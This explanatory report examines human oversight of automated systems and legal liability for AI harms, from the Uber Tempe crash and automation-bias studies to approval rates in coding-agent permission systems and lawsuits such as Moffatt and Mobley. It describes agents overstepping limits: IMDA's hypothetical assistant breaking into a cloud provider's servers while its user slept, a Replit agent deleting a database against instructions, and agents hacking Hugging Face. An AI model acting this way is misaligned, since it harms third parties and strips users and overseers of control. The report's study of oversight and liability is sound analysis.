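| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
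| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, either the software was supposed to verify the danger or Vasquez was supposed to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the pause began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

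Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another.

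The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised how Uber had set up her job. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the footage, even though its few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. It had never disciplined Vasquez, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her footage. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures.

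Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that, with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

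### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it, but harms the operator. Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

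The Uber case only partly fits the idea. Vasquez alone was prosecuted for a crash to which Uber's design and staffing had contributed, which is the pattern Elish describes. But she had more control than the term suggests, since the NTSB estimated that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. A driver who gets control back too late to use it is a clearer example. Hoffmann reports that American regulators found many crashes in which driver-assistance software passed control to the driver less than a second before impact.

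A company that expects its reviewers to take the blame has less reason to make sure they can do their job. Adding a human reviewer can therefore weaken accountability if the reviewer is there mainly to be named as responsible for the decision.

### Green's review of government policies

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and a third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful".

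Green compared what these policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by saying that a person makes the final decision.

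He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. Under such a rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to explain how officials could check a risk score without knowing the reasons for it.

Green bases his first conclusion largely on experiments and case studies, and he did not measure error rates in offices covered by the 41 policies. Michigan's experience is consistent with that conclusion, since many of the state's fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved.

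### Experiments on people who check AI advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, the researchers deliberately gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half correctly (about 46%) when the suggestion was wrong, though there were only five of them.

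Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training to diagnose six cases. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice if they wished. Those who were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, people tended to make the result worse by overruling it at the wrong times.

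That is a serious objection to giving people a veto over every decision of an accurate program. But these experiments mostly measure average performance, and oversight is often meant to catch rare, serious errors. A benefits office might accept slightly more small errors if its clerks reliably stopped the few that would leave a family unable to pay rent. Few experiments test how well people catch such errors under ordinary working conditions.

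### How often users approve what an agent asks

Programmers who use AI agents do this kind of checking for hours at a time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was originally set to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, an alternative in which the software makes these approval decisions and safeguards check each action before it runs (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported at the time that users were approving 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that auto mode was now standard for individual and team customers.

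A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day, of which five are harmful. A reviewer who refuses three of the harmful requests and 27 harmless ones approves 97% of them. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but would stop a harmful one only about once a week.

Anthropic tested how often human testers and its automatic classifier stopped commands known to be dangerous, and the blog Hyrax reports the results. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

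Anthropic published these figures to support a change that lets its product work longer without interruption, so independent researchers should repeat the test. The classifier may also do worse on mistakes Claude makes on its own than on the commands in the test, since models with a common origin may miss the same things. But the size of the gap and the fall after only 50 requests are hard to dismiss.

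### What volume and fatigue do to a good reviewer

If an agent makes *N* requests a day, a share *h* of them are harmful and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the number of harmful actions that get through is

*N* × *h* × (1 − *c*).

A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful requests is good by the standard of Anthropic's test. If that reviewer handles 1,000 requests a day and five are harmful, two harmful actions still get through each day, or 730 a year.

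| Requests a day | Harmful requests | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 17% for the first 50 requests, then 5% | 4.7 |
| 10,000, with ten reviewers | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 10,000, with one reviewer | 50 | 20%, because of haste | 40 |

The second row uses the rates from Anthropic's test and assumes that harmful requests arrive evenly through the day. The reviewer then stops about one harmful action every three or four days. The catch rate in the last row is a guess, but the reviewer would have to rush. Over an eight-hour day, one person has 29 seconds for each of 1,000 requests and less than three seconds for each of 10,000.

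Refusals also wear reviewers down. The careful reviewer who refuses 30 requests a day is wrong about 27 of them, and each mistake delays somebody's work. A manager who sees only the delays may press the reviewer to refuse fewer requests.

### Where human checks work

Some of the best evidence for human oversight comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a program that scores each family's risk to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when its score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had information that the score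 did not reflect, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only the program's output does not have this basis for disagreeing with it.

People also do better when software directs their attention to the riskiest cases. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two almost equal groups for breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software scored the scans, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest. In results published in 2025, screening with the software found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Both groups had radiologists, so the trial cannot show how many of the software's errors they corrected.

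It also matters when people form their own judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested 199 people who made choices about food with help from an imperfect AI system. Designs that made people think before relying on the AI's advice, for instance by committing to their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. People liked these designs less, so an office that adopts one may have to resist pressure to drop it. Hoffmann notes that explanations can make cognitive biases worse, and that people who know more about AI sometimes distrust good advice.

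Airports plant images of weapons in X-rays of luggage, which keeps security staff alert and measures how many they catch. An office could plant errors in its files for the same reasons. Ghanem also recommends checking a sample of an agent's actions thoroughly instead of approving each one, provided the agent can take only limited, reversible actions. Ghanem predicts that this would catch more errors when there are many actions to review, but that remains a hypothesis.

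Another way to reduce the number of requests is *sandboxing*, which confines a coding agent to certain files and network connections. In October 2025 Anthropic said that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. In the worked example, that would leave 160 requests a day and give the reviewer three minutes for each. If those 160 still included all five harmful requests, and the extra time raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, one harmful request would get through each day instead of two.

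People may also use their judgement better on a whole plan than on its separate steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The figure for plans suggests that users read them, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because many of the rejections are probably about taste or efficiency.

None of these designs helps if the danger arrives faster than a person can react. In those cases an automatic control has to act first, and people have to set its limits in advance. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, monitored in real time whether drivers were paying attention, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second pause and changed how the software tracked pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software braked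 more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg without the driver's help.

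## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Uber settled privately with Elaine Herzberg's family, so no civil court decided how much of the Tempe crash was the company's fault. Her family at least knew whose car had hit her and who had written its software. People harmed by other AI systems may have to find out which of several companies to sue, then prove what went wrong inside a program they can't examine. Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary compensation claims can overcome these problems or legislators need to change the rules.

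### A negligence claim against the companies behind an agent

A contract usually determines which of its parties pays for a mistake. Someone outside the contract normally has to sue for *negligence*, or harm caused by carelessness. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community how these steps apply to AI agents. Its discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) reports their views and works through an invented case.

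In the example, company Y sells a personal assistant built on another developer's model. Under Y's terms, users are responsible for whatever the agent does. Alice, a customer, links the agent to a document containing her card details, which she stores with a cloud provider, Z. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything high-impact, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. According to the agent's written reasoning, it would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

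To decide whether one party owed another a duty of care, Singapore's courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the two were closely enough connected (proximity). The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Proximity is harder to show, because Y has no relationship with those customers and a duty to them might become a duty to everybody on the internet. One possible answer to that concern is that companies sell agents for large-scale use and already expect to fix security flaws that affect strangers.

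**Breach.** A court would look at what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done.

| Party | What it controlled | What it might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and general safety limits | Train the model to obey instructions and refuse illegal acts, and warn Y of remaining weaknesses |
| Maker of the browser tool | The software that clicks and types for the agent | Block sites known to be harmful, although the tool worked as intended |
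| Y | The finished agent and its permissions | Test whether the agent respects limits, and build in approval steps |
| Alice | Her instructions | Watch the agent while it works |
| Z | The security of its servers | Guard against agents in particular, although it met industry standards |

Nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable for such a new product. Alice is the hardest to blame, because the group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and supervising the assistant would have meant staying up until midnight, which she was using it to avoid. Y is more exposed to liability if its software let the agent ignore her instruction, as Replit's did when an agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. But all five parties may have taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail and the victims would bear the loss.

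**Causation.** The agent's behaviour depended on its training, Y's settings and Alice's words. To separate their effects, Z might need training data, logs and code that other companies keep secret. The agent's written reasoning would help Alice, because it suggests that a better instruction would have made no difference. But such reasoning does not reliably show why a model acted. Some members of the group thought that courts could handle this, as they have handled other complicated evidence. Others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint the fault.

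The type of loss must have been foreseeable, but the way it came about need not have been. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that people might lose money, even if it never imagined the agent stealing from other users' accounts. Z's claim may therefore depend on whether a court describes the harm broadly, as financial loss, or narrowly, as a cyberattack by an assistant booking a class. The paper appeared two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A developer would now find it much harder to argue that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into a server to finish a task. In England and the United States, Z's claim might still fail because courts there often refuse to compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

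A claimant has to succeed at all four steps. If the chance of success is 70% at each step and the chances are independent, the claimant wins about 24% of the time. The average wrongful Robodebt demand was A$4,070, so a claim for that amount would be worth about A$980 on average, before the claimant pays a lawyer or a technical expert. Most of the group thought the common law could deal with many cases involving agents, but for small losses that is true mainly if people can sue together.

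### Air Canada's chatbot

Businesses have had little success blaming their own chatbots. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in his family. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

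In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission", as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts.

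The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The facts were unusually simple, because Air Canada ran the website, sold the ticket and kept the money. The case doesn't establish whether a customer could sue the company that supplied a chatbot, or who would pay if an AI agent harmed somebody who had never dealt with the airline.

### The company that supplies hiring software

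*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier can be held liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived at about 1.30 am on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

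In July 2024 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' *agent*, in the legal sense of a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The remaining claims were mostly of *disparate impact*, which require Mobley to prove that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but not that anyone intended it.

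On 22 June 2026 Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss the amended lawsuit, Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She allowed claims under California law from people who lived and had applied for jobs outside the state. These people had alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin did not decide whether the software discriminates.

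Workday denies this, and said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". On 10 November it asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim, and to prevent wider class actions that it says could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses its own settings, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined.

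Part of that argument is reasonable, because a feature that an employer had switched off cannot have harmed its applicants. But only Workday and its customers have records of which employers used which features. If Lin breaks up the group, each applicant will have to obtain those records alone, for a job they may have had little chance of getting.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including some that treated the app as a defective product. The judge declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

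A product liability claim can be easier to prove than a negligence claim because it focuses on whether the product was defective. Garcia's case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle it and several others on undisclosed terms.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The company denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI over suicides and other psychological harm followed in November 2025. The Ukrainian news site inshe.tv reported in autumn 2026 that eight American states were suing the company over harm to children.

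The law on these cases seems to have moved little since the Florida ruling. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's review from November, still uses it as the example of a court treating AI as a product, though the ruling only allowed a claim to continue. Causation remains the hardest issue because a company can point to other troubles in the person's life. In response, the family may have months of recorded conversations, more detailed evidence than most other victims of AI systems have.

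### Whose intention counts when an agent breaks in

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they have lost at least US$5,000. But it generally applies only if someone accessed a computer intentionally and without permission. Dickinson Wright points out that a company may not know its AI agent is breaking into anything.

A Singapore case suggests how a court might look for intention behind a program. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. To reverse the trades, the exchange had to show that the other side knew of the mistake. The majority of the Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no such knowledge and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would recognise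 the price as an error. IMDA notes that the majority's approach fits AI agents badly, because an agent may do things its programmer never considered. A company could then escape liability because its product was unpredictable.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws over hacking by its agents. In its defence, OpenAI has pointed out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back an unsafe model. These steps may prevent another attack, but they came after the July break-in and have little bearing on who should pay for it. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, seeking limits on how the company develops and markets its models.

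Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with the problem of intention. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop the company.

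If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they hacked. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable after six weeks of warnings. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help Mobley or a household whose benefit payment was stopped. Like the bills on stopping models, it has not become law.

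Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that a company whose faulty product causes harm has to pay (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). His bill with Murphy is narrower, since it still requires knowledge and a failure to take care. An earlier bill he introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin is closer to his comparison with faulty products, because it would classify AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

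### What California and Europe have changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the system caused it autonomously. The law does not make the claimant's case any easier to prove, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, what was foreseeable and how far others were at fault. Under this law, Y in IMDA's example could not avoid a claim by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted the break-in.

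The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person.

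The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. That leaves out much of the harm from AI systems.

| Harm | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A driverless car's faulty software kills a pedestrian | Yes |
| A defective chatbot causes a teenager's psychiatric illness | Yes |
| A program wrongly stops a household's benefit | No, if the loss is only financial |
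| A biased program rejects a job applicant | No, discrimination alone is not enough |
| An agent breaks into a company's servers | No, only individuals can claim |

Manufacturers can still avoid liability in most cases if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An AI developer might use this defence for behaviour that no test had revealed.

A second EU law would have helped more of these victims. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by companies. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and individuals whose losses the product directive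 does not cover, still depend on national law.

Italy may have gone further. Its AI law of September 2025 authorised the government to change the burden of proof in civil claims and to create offences for failing to take safety measures. inshe.tv reports that the penalties now include up to five years in prison, or eight if the failure endangers state security, and that courts will presume the AI system caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. The article does not name a decree, so these rules may still be a draft.

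### Contracts that pass the bill to the customer

Legislators have been trying to make AI companies pay for harm, but some of those companies have been writing contracts that make their customers pay instead. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes terms that took effect on 30 October 2026 and make businesses using Meta's products "solely responsible" for the risks of AI features. Separate terms for Meta's business agents require the customer to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if somebody sues over what an agent does.

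If an airline used such an agent on WhatsApp and it repeated the mistake Air Canada's chatbot made, the airline would owe the passenger a refund. If the passenger also sued Meta, the airline might have to pay for Meta's defence. Meta built the model and is better placed to correct it, but has little financial reason to do so beyond keeping its customers.

British suppliers of AI agents usually promise to take reasonable care or follow good industry practice, but don't guarantee accurate results, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*. Their contracts often also put the risk of a wrong output on the customer. If a careful supplier's agent makes an expensive mistake, the customer will probably bear the cost.

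Banks are giving consumers similar terms. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated an outside AI agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission. The proof matters because customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems without the bank knowing. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have also put the risk of outside agents on customers, although Citi's terms don't apply to its own agents. The marketing professor Kacy Kim observes in the article that consumers approve goals, not every click. A customer who told an agent to find a better savings account may therefore have to pay for a transfer they never saw.

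Consumer law limits unfair terms in many countries, and these terms apply only as far as the law allows. Publicity can also lead companies to change their terms. OpenAI narrowed a waiver of legal claims in its ChatGPT Business Hub terms on 18 November, hours after a reporter asked about it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. In IMDA's example, Y's terms might make Alice responsible in a dispute with Y, but they can't stop Z from suing Y.

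### Fault, strict liability and compulsory insurance

People who want to keep liability based on fault argue that it rewards care and adapts to new technology. *Strict liability* makes a company pay for harm caused by its product or activity, even if the company was careful. Supporters of strict liability want to spare victims from having to find the company's mistake.

To compare the two, suppose a company's agents cause ten accidents a year, each costing somebody else US$1 million. Testing would cost the company US$2 million and prevent seven of the accidents, and courts would accept it as reasonable care.

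| Rule | Company's cost with testing | Company's cost without testing | Victims' unpaid losses if it picks the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, and every victim can prove carelessness | US$2 million | US$10 million | US$3 million |
| Fault, but one victim in ten can prove carelessness | US$2 million | US$1 million | US$9 million |
| Strict liability | US$5 million | US$10 million | None |

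A fault rule works well in the first row, although three unlucky victims get nothing. In the second row, few victims can use the rule and the company saves money by not testing, so the rule protects neither the victims nor the public. This is the most serious objection to relying on fault for AI agents.

Under strict liability, a careful company pays as much for each accident as a careless one, but it has fewer accidents, as the third row shows. The Business Times is therefore mostly wrong to make the common objection that a careful company would have to pay just as much as a careless one and so would stop testing. The objection is stronger when applied to users. If Alice never has to pay, she has less reason to give her agent sensible instructions, though a court could reduce her compensation if her own carelessness contributed to a loss she suffered.

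A better objection to strict liability is that it might keep useful products off the market, because the harm an agent causes can spread almost without limit. Strict liability could also favour the more dangerous option. If Waymo had to pay for every injury its cars caused, while human drivers paid only for injuries they caused through carelessness, the rule would add to the cost of Waymo's cars even though they have the better safety record.

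IMDA's group also disagreed about whether agents are dangerous enough to justify strict liability. Some compared an agent that exceeds its instructions to the water in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which a landowner had to pay after his reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's mine, even though he had not been careless. Others were reluctant to call agents dangerous in that sense. As a compromise, strict liability could apply only to high-risk uses or consumer products, or the amount owed could be capped. Courts could also keep the fault rule but presume the company was careless unless it proves otherwise, which would help in the situation in the second row of the table.

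Neither rule helps much if the company can't pay. A developer with US$1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing US$100 billion in damage imposes an expected loss of US$1 billion on others. But it can lose at most what it owns, so its expected loss is only US$10 million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed requiring developers to carry insurance and allowing courts to award extra damages after a smaller accident that might have become a catastrophe.

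Compulsory insurance already works for cars. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured car injures somebody while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This spares the victim a long technical dispute. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems, along with strict liability up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission did not include either in its 2022 proposal.

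Insurers would need to estimate how often agents cause harm, which they can't yet do from the incident records. Another difficulty is that many customers use the same model. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a US$1 million claim in a year, it expects to pay US$10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than US$20 million is less than 0.2%. If one fault in a shared model causes all the claims together, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing US$1 billion.

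Some insurers are already limiting their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If governments made insurance compulsory and insurers refused to sell it, the requirement would in effect ban the AI product. Governments could cap the cover or pay for the largest losses themselves, but then taxpayers would bear part of the risk.

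### Rulings that would settle the main questions

A final judgment in *Mobley* that is upheld on appeal would show whether a software supplier can be liable for decisions its customers say they made themselves. The court may first rule on Workday's request to break up the group of plaintiffs, and that ruling could matter more to people with small losses.

An appeal court would have to decide whether chatbot conversations are products or protected speech, and what a family must show to prove that they contributed to a death. For agents that break into computers, the most useful case would be a negligence claim by a victim who had no contract with the developer. It would test the duty to strangers and what developers could foresee after July 2026. The non-profit's suit against OpenAI may end before a court reaches those questions, because California's computer-access law gives the owner or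 lessee of the computer or data the right to sue.

The European Court of Justice will probably have to decide when unexpected behaviour makes an AI system defective, and whether a developer can avoid paying because no test would have revealed the defect. Courts will also have to rule on terms such as Wells Fargo's when a customer loses money through their agent's mistake.

These rulings could take years, and a company can prevent one by settling, as Uber and Character Technologies did.
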